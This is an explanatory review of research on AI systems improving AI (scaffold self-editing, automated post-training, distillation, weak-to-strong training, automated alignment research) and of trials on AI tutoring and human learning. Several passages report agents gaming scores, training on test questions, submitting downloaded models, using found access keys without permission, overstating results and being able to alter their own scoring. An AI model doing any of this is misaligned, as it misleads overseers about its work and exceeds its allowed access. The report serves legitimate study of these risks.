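Coding and grading are only small parts of AI research. The company Weco AI designed its system, AIDE², to improve research agents, which try many changes to a piece of code to raise a score. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an inner loop, in which a research agent works on a task, and an outer loop, in which an editing agent rewrites the research agent's code. The editing agent can change how the research agent searches, what it remembers, what its prompts contain and which solution it submits, but can't change the weights of any model.

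The system accepts or rejects each rewrite as follows:

1. The editing agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the best one.
2. The new version works on a set of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and agent building, with a fixed budget in dollars for each.
3. It sees a public score while it works, and submits one solution per task.
4. The system scores those solutions on private data and averages the results.
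5. If the average beats the best so far, the new version replaces it.

Because the budget is fixed, a version can't win by using more resources. The private data reveals which versions merely fit the public score. Of the rejected rewrites that were graded, about a quarter beat the current best version on the public score but not on the private one.

In eight days AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own research agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. The grades are noisy and the system keeps the highest, so some of this rise could be luck. The results on four benchmarks not used for selection therefore matter more.

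| Benchmark | Original agent | After 47 steps | After 85 steps | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization contests (ALE-Bench) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Machine learning contests (MLE-Bench) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Machine learning research code (FML-Bench) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

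The gains carried over to all four. Weather forecasting is the most interesting case because the selection tasks included nothing like it, although it is a single task with three runs per agent. Both improved agents found nearly the same solution in every run, while the original and the human-built agent came close to it at most once.

Later rounds did not improve the agent faster than earlier ones. AIDE² accepted five rewrites in the first 47 steps and two in the remaining 52. Between steps 47 and 85, only the result on optimization contests clearly rose. Despite the study's title, the same human-built agent from Weco did the editing throughout the main run, so there was little reason to expect improvement to accelerate.

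Much of the gain came from spending the budget better. The original agent put the full history of its attempts into every prompt, while the final agent used a short summary, which made prompts 7 to 50 times shorter on most tasks and left money for more attempts. The final agent also switched between five styles of solution, such as cautious or aggressive, so that it didn't keep refining one idea. One change, a rule for avoiding lucky high scores, never affected which solution the agent chose.

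The final agent also cheated less. In a separate test, agents sped up small pieces of code that run on AI chips. Srikanth and colleagues counted a case as cheating if the code crashed or lost most of its speedup in real training. This happened in 21 of 38 cases with the original agent and 12 with the final one. They did not select for less cheating and can't say which rewrites reduced it. During the main run, the agent fixed a scoring script in which one failed test crashed all the others. The repair was helpful, but an agent with this ability can also corrupt its own scoring.

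A better scaffold can raise performance as much as a better model can. With a budget of $20 per attempt at the optimization contests, the cheap model Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in the improved scaffold, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the original one. A safety test that uses a single scaffold could therefore underestimate what the same model will do a week later in a better one.

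Srikanth and colleagues tested whether the improved agent was also better at improving agents, in what they call an ignition test. They made the agent from step 47 the editing agent and compared it with the human-built one. Each ran three times for 50 steps, starting from the same research agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the new editor and 0.782 for the human-built one. The new editor got close to its final level in about 20 steps instead of 40, but three runs each are too few to show that it was faster. Both averages are also close to the main run's 0.778, which may mean that a scaffold around Gemini 3 Flash can't do much better on these tasks. If so, even a much better editor could not have raised the grades much.

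### Improving the machinery of training

Editing a scaffold does not change the model itself. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind (Novikov et al., 2025), instead improved code that Google uses to train and run its models. It combines Gemini language models, which propose changes to a program, with automatic tests that score each change and an archive of the best programs.

One result was a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, the basic calculation in training. It made that code 23 percent faster on average, but the code took up only about a twentieth of Gemini's training time, so the total fell by 1 percent. Another program, which assigns jobs to machines in data centres, recovered 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide. A third sped up part of the attention calculation, which language models use to relate words to one another, by about 32 percent.

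These savings are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but they amount to little self-improvement. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a 1 percent saving equals just over three days of ordinary progress. The saving also helps AlphaEvolve only indirectly, through the next Gemini model, and a model that trains 1 percent faster is not noticeably better at proposing changes. The saving in engineers' time may matter more, since AlphaEvolve did in days work that had taken specialists months.

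Newer models have moved from speeding up fixed steps to changing the training method. In one contest, the goal is to train a small image-recognition network to a set accuracy as fast as possible. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't add anything new to the existing record, so they started from an older one. Most of their gains came from shortening the training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Claude Fable brought new ideas and set a record, but it also exploited loopholes in the task the most. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol handled a larger piece of the work, carrying out the later stages of a smaller model's training from a loosely worded request.

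### Tests of open-ended research

The self-editing systems were all given a score to raise, but researchers often have to decide what to measure, and may not know for months whether an idea was good. Three tests from 2026 measure how well agents do this kind of work. None lets an agent change itself, so they test whether agents could do the work that self-improvement requires, but not whether agents get better by doing it.

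*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found. In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper describing it. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol's best method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2 percent. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not match it.

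This is a hard standard, because people publish the methods that work and nobody counts the failed ideas behind them. A typical researcher with the same budget might also have fallen far short, and the test covers only one method. Still, the test shows that these models could not reliably produce a good new method on demand.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that people had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors judged the resulting papers and rejected both. A second model with a different scaffold failed in the same ways. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) adds that the researchers recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes it harder to reinterpret the result afterwards. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be strict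 with a rival answer to their own question, though they are also the people most likely to notice a plausible mistake.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) obtained a much better result. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the 24 recruited experts did in their best attempt at each task. By this measure, models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

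All three results can be true because they cover different amounts of the work. TasteVal supplies the problem and someone to write the code, so a model only has to choose informative experiments and interpret them. Epoch AI's test also requires a new idea that beats existing methods by a wide margin. Kirgis and colleagues required a whole project, including an argument that would convince an expert. If a project has five stages and an agent does each one well enough 80 percent of the time, it completes about 33 percent of projects. Perfecting one stage, such as choosing experiments, raises that only to 41 percent.

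TasteVal and Epoch AI also differ in the models they test and in their standards of comparison. TasteVal compares a model with people attempting the same tasks, while Epoch AI compares it with one of the successes of a whole field. The results may soon be out of date. In a November 2026 METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that the abilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

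In Epoch AI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 also overstated their results. If a self-improving system relied on such reports, it would adopt a method that barely worked and build the next round on it. AIDE² avoids this by scoring every solution on private data, which is possible when the goal is a numerical score. Chen and colleagues distinguish verifying results from the earlier step of choosing what is worth evaluating. None of the self-editing systems makes that choice for itself.

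## Experiments in which one AI trains another

An AI agent that can train models can use that skill on a separate model. What this means for self-improvement depends on whether the student can surpass its teacher. Suppose each model trains the next, and every student reaches 95 percent of its teacher's level on some scale. After ten generations, capability has fallen to 60 percent of its starting level. If every student instead surpasses its teacher by 5 percent, capability has risen by 63 percent and can keep rising. Teaching that only brings weaker models closer to the teacher's level can spread capability widely but can't raise the highest level any model has reached.

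### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually stronger. In the technique Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to its possible outputs. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal enough of these probabilities, so outsiders collect the teacher's written answers and train the student to predict them.

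Distillation is cheap because the teacher model has to answer each question only once. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Reuters adds that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

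Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation can bring very large gains in an area where a developer has no training process of its own. But a teacher model's answers sometimes make the student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. Lambert also writes in *How distillation is used today* that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

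A distilled student can overtake its teacher. If developers discard the teacher's wrong answers, the student learns from better answers than the teacher normally gives. This uses the generation–verification gap, with one model generating the answers and another learning from those that pass the check. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from versions of Opus. In such cases the extra ability comes from the verifier or from the student's other training, since imitation alone could at best reproduce the teacher.

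### How much Chinese models owe to American ones

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June it alleged another 28.8 million exchanges by operators it linked to Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, notes that these are the company's allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts.

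Lambert estimated that the exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's comparable training set had 20 billion, so that amount is enough to improve a model noticeably. He thought DeepSeek's share would have a negligible effect.

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Beren Millidge also argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distillation gives a model a very good start in reasoning but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that when American officials accused Moonshot of distilling its Kimi K3 model, researchers replied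 that the evidence was lacking.

Lambert's technical argument is the best reason to doubt the official's claim. Developers now get much of a model's final performance from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. Producing those attempts takes most of the computing power, and another model's attempts can't replace them. Distillation therefore helps at the start of a long process that the student's developer still has to carry out. Lambert also thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have been Kimi K3's teacher.

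Changes in the gap over time don't settle the dispute. SCSP's chart shows the American lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then growing to 9 by November 2025. The largest alleged campaign, Alibaba's, ran from April to June 2026, so it can't explain that narrowing, though earlier distillation might. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models in December. That lag is consistent with distillation, since a distilled model has to lag behind its teacher, but having fewer chips would also put a company behind. SCSP concedes that benchmark scores can't separate home-grown progress from distillation.

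A better test would be whether Chinese developers keep progressing when American developers slow down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) raise this in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* because American companies might agree to slow their work for safety. If Chinese developers depended mainly on American models, their progress would slow too. If not, they would catch up and could go ahead. The public evidence shows that distillation helps Chinese developers, but not that they would stall without it.

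### Traits that come with the training data

A student model can pick up its teacher's preferences as well as its skills. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises. They instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a student on the numbers alone, with no mention of cats. The student sometimes became fond of cats too, and brought them up in its replies with "Purrfect!"

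Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model. Another group found it in a small Gemma model. It generally did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models. The effect may therefore pose less risk to a company that distils a rival's model than to one that uses its own models to produce training data for their successors, as self-improvement requires. Filtering the data for objectionable content would not help, because the numbers contain none.

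The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the original weights unchanged. If that is right, the risk may be much lower when developers train all of a model's weights. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the results on its models are hard to interpret.

### Learning from a weaker model

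In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a weak model could train a stronger one. They were interested in a future problem, how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model to stand in for the people. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
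2. Have it label new examples, and fine-tune a large pretrained model on those labels, mistakes included.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

The ceiling is the score from step 3. If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student scores 75 percent and the ceiling is 90 percent, the PGR is 0.5. A student that merely copied its supervisor would have a PGR of zero.

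The students usually did better than their supervisors. GPT-4, trained by a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. Burns and colleagues achieved this by adding a training term that rewarded the student for keeping its confident answers when the supervisor disagreed. They closed much less of the gap between the supervisor's performance and the student's full ability when they trained models to predict which chatbot replies people prefer.

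A student can surpass its supervisor because it has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining. Suppose the supervisor sorts film reviews into good and bad and gets 20 percent wrong at random. The student already represents the difference between praise and criticism, and that difference fits the labels better than any other simple pattern, so the student learns it and ignores the random errors. But if the supervisor always mistakes sarcasm for praise, the student can learn that mistake too. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this in a simplified mathematical model. The proof requires that pretraining put the student near a good solution, after which the student improves for a while and levels off at a limit set by the supervisor's bias.

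Weak-to-strong training could support growth over many generations, but the growth would come from somewhere else. Suppose pretraining raises the ceiling by 10 points with each new model, and each model supervises the next with the same PGR, *r*. The models then settle at a constant distance below their ceilings:

distance = 10 × (1 − *r*) / *r*

With a PGR of 0.5, the models stay 10 points below the ceiling, and with a PGR of 0.2 they stay 40 points below. In both cases they improve by 10 points per generation, the rate at which pretraining raises the ceiling. A better supervisor brings out more of the ability the student already has. The chain could fall further behind if the PGR dropped as the gap widened, and *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found smaller gains when the supervisor was much smaller than the student.

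The method can also fail when the supervisor has to label data unlike its training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested this in image recognition with 19 types of image corruption. With 11 of them, the student performed worse than its supervisor.

In 2026 Anthropic had agents based on Claude look for better ways to do weak-to-strong training. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that the agents outperformed human researchers on the problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that nine agents working in parallel reached a PGR of 0.97 on a set of chat data after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But the agents could measure their progress only because the experimenters had the correct answers, which are needed to calculate a PGR. Nobody would have those answers in the situation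 Burns and colleagues worried about.

### Agents that run the whole training process

*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether an agent can do post-training on its own, turning a raw pretrained model into a useful one. The agent gets a small base model, a benchmark on which to raise the model's score, and ten hours on one H100, a data-centre chip. According to Epoch AI's summary, the agent may choose any data and method but gets no starter code or human help, and the final score covers four base models and seven benchmarks.

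In the original tests, the best agent averaged 23.2 percent, while the versions the models' own developers had released averaged 51.1 percent. *TrainExplorer* (2026) has newer results for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B. The table shows its scores, in percent, after GPT-5.6 Sol trained it.

| Benchmark | Base model | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools (BFCL) | 0.0 | 93.5 | 84.0 |
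| Health questions (HealthBench) | 0.0 | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 4.9 | 30.5 | 33.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 21.1 | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 6.1 | 56.1 | 70.1 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | – | 15.0 | 26.7 |
| Open-ended requests (ArenaHard) | 0.4 | 13.6 | 49.2 |
| Weighted average | 4.5 | 36.5 | 44.8 |

On average, GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79 percent of the gap between the base model and the official version, and it beat the official version at using tools. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 30.8 percent. It did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on open-ended requests, with 37.2 percent, but reached only 47 percent on tool use and 29 percent on programming.

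Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. The science questions have four options each, so random guessing would score 25 percent. The base model scored only 4.9 percent, probably because it mostly failed to answer in the required form, and most of the rise to 30.5 may come from fixing that. The comparison also favours the agent because it trains a model for one benchmark at a time, while the official version is a single model that has to handle all kinds of tasks. But ten hours on one chip is very little for this kind of work.

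Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, or by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own. Some used access keys they had found to generate training data with another company's model, which is distillation without permission. A developer who judged such an agent only by its scores would overestimate its skill at training models, and the student model might have learned little beyond the answers to one test.

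Better scaffolds can raise scores on this benchmark by organising the search for data or imposing a fixed workflow. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) takes a step towards recursion by generating many post-training tasks and training a model on records of agents' work on them, so that it gets better at post-training. Developers can thus train for skill at improving models, at least where the student's score is easy to measure.

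### Fixing ten faults in small models

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten faults in other models, which had between two and seven billion weights. The faults included deception, making up facts and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, trained the student for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. They shared their results with one another. They could not distil from Claude or any larger model, so the improvement had to come from the method, and most methods used the student's own answers as training material. The score for each benchmark was

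share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. A method that produced no improvement on one benchmark therefore scored zero overall, however much it improved the others.

The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements mostly persisted in Petri, an audit in which another AI invents situations that might provoke the fault. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

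For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety worked for up to eight hours and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the researchers closed 20 percent. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

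Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison shows that an agent with quick feedback beats a person without any, but it is still unknown whether the agent would beat a person with the same feedback. Agents are still much cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

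All ten students became worse at following detailed instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The check on general ability missed these drops because it used only 200 test questions, so it could detect only losses of more than about 11 to 13 points. Monitors flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of those 39, an agent trained the same model again, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

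In a smaller experiment with the roles reversed, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. The best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65 percent on the audit, compared with 72 percent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. A weaker model can therefore do useful work on a stronger one, but the score may be inflated because Sonnet 5 optimised for the same audit. The training changed how Opus 4.8 behaved, but the experiment doesn't show that it made Opus 4.8 more capable.

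### Choosing what to try

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents could test 150 ideas, so they did not need good judgment about which ones were promising. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured that judgment directly by asking models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The preferences of experienced researchers served as the correct answers.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77 percent of the time. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

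Agreement with researchers is an imperfect measure of judgment because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. The researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time before they discussed the proposals, and the benchmark keeps only pairs on which they were confident and saw a large difference. A commenter in the online discussion of *TASTE* estimated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 had used very little computation, which may be too little for either to form a considered opinion. Models have done well at choosing experiments in TasteVal, where the research problem was already fixed, so their weakness may be in deciding which problems are worth working on, or in predicting what experts will like.

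Quick tests can make up for poor judgment about which experiments to run. On one chip, 150 half-hour training runs take about three days. If each run took a month, they would take more than twelve years, and choosing the right ones would matter a great deal. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect slow tests to become a problem for alignment, since some faults may appear only when an agent works for days. They worry that safety could then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

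### What a score can cover

One AI system can already improve another when a computer can easily score the results and the system being trained has most of the ability it needs from pretraining. These conditions hold for much of programming, mathematics and tool use, but for less of a doctor's or manager's work.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a rough measure of general capability. An agent could try to raise a score on it, but the index predicts performance on other tasks only if nobody trains for its particular questions. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which covers three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, describes agents that raised a score without doing what the task was meant to achieve, and sometimes cheated openly. Each project produced a couple of hundred batches of changes full of jargon, and researchers who read them often got the wrong impression.

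*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that agents asked to judge whether the next model is safe could, without intending to deceive, produce a convincing but badly mistaken assessment, because people can't reliably check the research behind it. A developer might then release a dangerous model believing it was safe.

All the students in these experiments also started as models that people had pretrained. To raise the limit that pretraining sets on a student's capabilities, an AI system would have to improve pretraining itself, where a full-scale test of one idea can occupy a large data centre for weeks.

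## Trials of whether AI makes people think and learn better

AI systems can train people as well as other models, but someone who works better with an AI's help has not necessarily learned anything. Studies therefore have to separate two kinds of gain:

- performance gain = score of people using AI − score of a similar group working without it
- learning gain = later score of the AI group − later score of the other group, with nobody using AI

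Measuring whether AI improves learning requires a comparison group, because almost everyone gets better with practice. If a student goes from 50 to 55 percent with AI while similar students reach 60 without it, that student would probably have learned more without AI.

AI can produce one of the two gains while causing a loss in the other. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the students practised it and then took an exam on similar problems without notes or computers. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or a guarded version that had the correct solutions and gave hints instead of answers.

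| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guarded chatbot | 65% | 32% |

Students most often asked the ordinary chatbot for the answer, which it got right only about half the time. Its errors in reasoning had no clear effect on exam scores, so Bastani and colleagues think students did badly because they had used it as a crutch. Students with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the guarded one thought they had done better on the exam than they would have otherwise. The guarded chatbot prevented the harm to learning but produced no gain, even though it more than doubled practice scores.

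### Tutors in schools and universities

Education researchers usually express learning gains in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary. A gain of 0.3 standard deviations would lift an average student above about 62 percent of the others.

*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 194 physics students at Harvard were each assigned one lesson at home with an AI tutor and another in a class built around activities instead of lecturing. The tutor used GPT-4, but the researchers supplied worked solutions and had it lead students through each problem in steps. The median test score rose from 2.75 before the lessons to 4.5 with the AI tutor and 3.5 in class. The AI lesson also took less time, a median of 49 minutes compared with an hour in class.

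*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank trial of an after-school programme in Nigeria. Students aged about 15 worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot on English lessons, twice a week for six weeks, while teachers supplied opening prompts and kept them on task. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes trials of Medly, an AI platform that British students used to revise for science exams.

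In the largest test of individual tutoring, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), students spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with an expert human tutor, or watching unrelated videos. Before and after, they answered questions like those in the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* reports the results of building an AI tutor into whole courses at a large American university.

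| Trial | Students | AI teaching | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and colleagues | 194 | One physics lesson | The same lesson in class | +0.63 standard deviations |
| De Simone and colleagues | 759 | Up to 18 hours of English | No extra lessons | +0.24 |
| *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* | 644 | Science revision | Usual revision | +0.33 |
| Northcutt and colleagues | 2,383 | One hour | Unrelated videos | +6.2 percentage points |
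| *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* | 2,379 | Access during a course | No access | −0.37 in final grades |

The Harvard trial has the most demanding comparison, since well-run classes of this kind usually teach more than lectures do. However, it covers only one lesson per student, and the analysis includes 174 test results from the class but only 142 from the AI lesson. If the most motivated students were more likely to finish the AI lesson at home, the trial would overstate the tutor's effect.

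The Nigerian programme also raised scores by 0.21 standard deviations on the schools' own English exam, which covered the whole year. This is good evidence that students learned more than the answers to one test. But the comparison group got no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of up to 18 extra hours of supervised English. Many students also dropped out, and only 64 percent of those offered the programme and 50 percent of the others took the final test. The effect remained positive when De Simone and colleagues adjusted for this. They also predict a gain of about 2.2 standard deviations from a full school year of sessions, but this assumes that later sessions help as much as early ones, which six weeks of data can't establish.

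In the GRE trial, AI tutors produced gains 0.6 percentage points smaller than human tutors did, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 2.2 points smaller to 1.0 larger. The gains were statistically equivalent overall and in mathematics, but not in the verbal section. AI tutoring led to one or two more correct answers out of 27 than watching videos did. Nobody in the trial practised alone for an hour, so Northcutt and colleagues can't tell how much of that improvement came from the tutor rather than from doing practice questions.

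The university trial is the most worrying of the five because it is closest to how most students get access to AI. Students with the tutor took part much less in their online course, by 0.90 standard deviations, and the estimated harm to grades was greater for those whose parents had not been to college. In the trials with positive results, the organisers mostly set aside time for studying with the AI. If an AI tutor is just made available, students may study less, even if an hour with it teaches them more. Final grades can also include work other than unaided tests, so the fall in grades may not entirely reflect a loss of learning.

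Age may matter too. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports on a study that hinted that a small amount of AI-powered math practice might help struggling middle-school students. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 studies able to test cause and effect, up from 20 in March 2026. It still advises against applying their results to American schools in general.

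### Asking for answers or for explanations

People using an ordinary chatbot choose how much of the work to give it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technology and write an essay on it. AI was allowed in a random half of the sessions. Students in those sessions scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI straight afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. They also wrote better essays without AI a week later.

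This result is the opposite of the Turkish one, although both trials used an ordinary chatbot and limited the time. The tasks were different. In Turkey, students learned to solve the problems by practising them, so they lost that practice when the chatbot solved the problems for them, but undergraduates who had ChatGPT explain gene editing still had to read the explanation.

Of the undergraduates who used AI, about 61 percent mainly worked with it, for example by asking it to explain things, while 9 percent had it do the work for them. The gains lasted for those who worked with it but faded for those who delegated. However, the delegating group probably had fewer than ten people, and because they chose to delegate, they may have been less interested in the topic from the start.

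In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied learning at work by having 52 programmers complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. This half scored 4.15 points lower than the others (0.74 standard deviations) on a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI. They also weren't significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort the AI users by what they did.

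| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find or check for errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

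These groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, so the table can't show that asking about concepts causes better learning. It does weaken the common explanation that people learn less simply because the AI writes the code, since the two best performers also had it write code. The largest gap between the AI users and the rest was in finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. People need the same skill to check AI-written code.

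Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether 10 to 15 minutes of AI use was enough to cause harm. In their first experiment, participants solved 12 fraction problems, and some people had GPT-5 in a sidebar. Everyone then tried three more problems without it. Those who had used the AI solved 57 percent of these, compared with 74 percent for the others, and gave up more often.

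The design exaggerated the effect because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could pass this check without knowing any arithmetic. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a test of ability at the start, the gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the groups no longer differed significantly in giving up. People who had asked the AI for hints did about as well as the comparison group, and those who had asked for answers did worse. A gap of 6 points after a few minutes is still notable, but it may only mean that the comparison group had practised fractions and the AI group hadn't.

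Experiments like this also depend on participants not using AI when asked not to. In early versions of the programming study, which used a different recruitment site, 25 to 35 percent of participants used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin changed sites and watched screen recordings to prevent this.

Studies of other tasks also found that people learned less when AI replaced practice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could request AI help. They tended to improve less when the help replaced their own reasoning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower skill growth, except among users connected with elite international competitions. Neither pattern proves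 that AI was the cause, since people who are struggling may ask for more help.

### Losing a skill

Using AI might also erode skills people already have. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it in the three months after.

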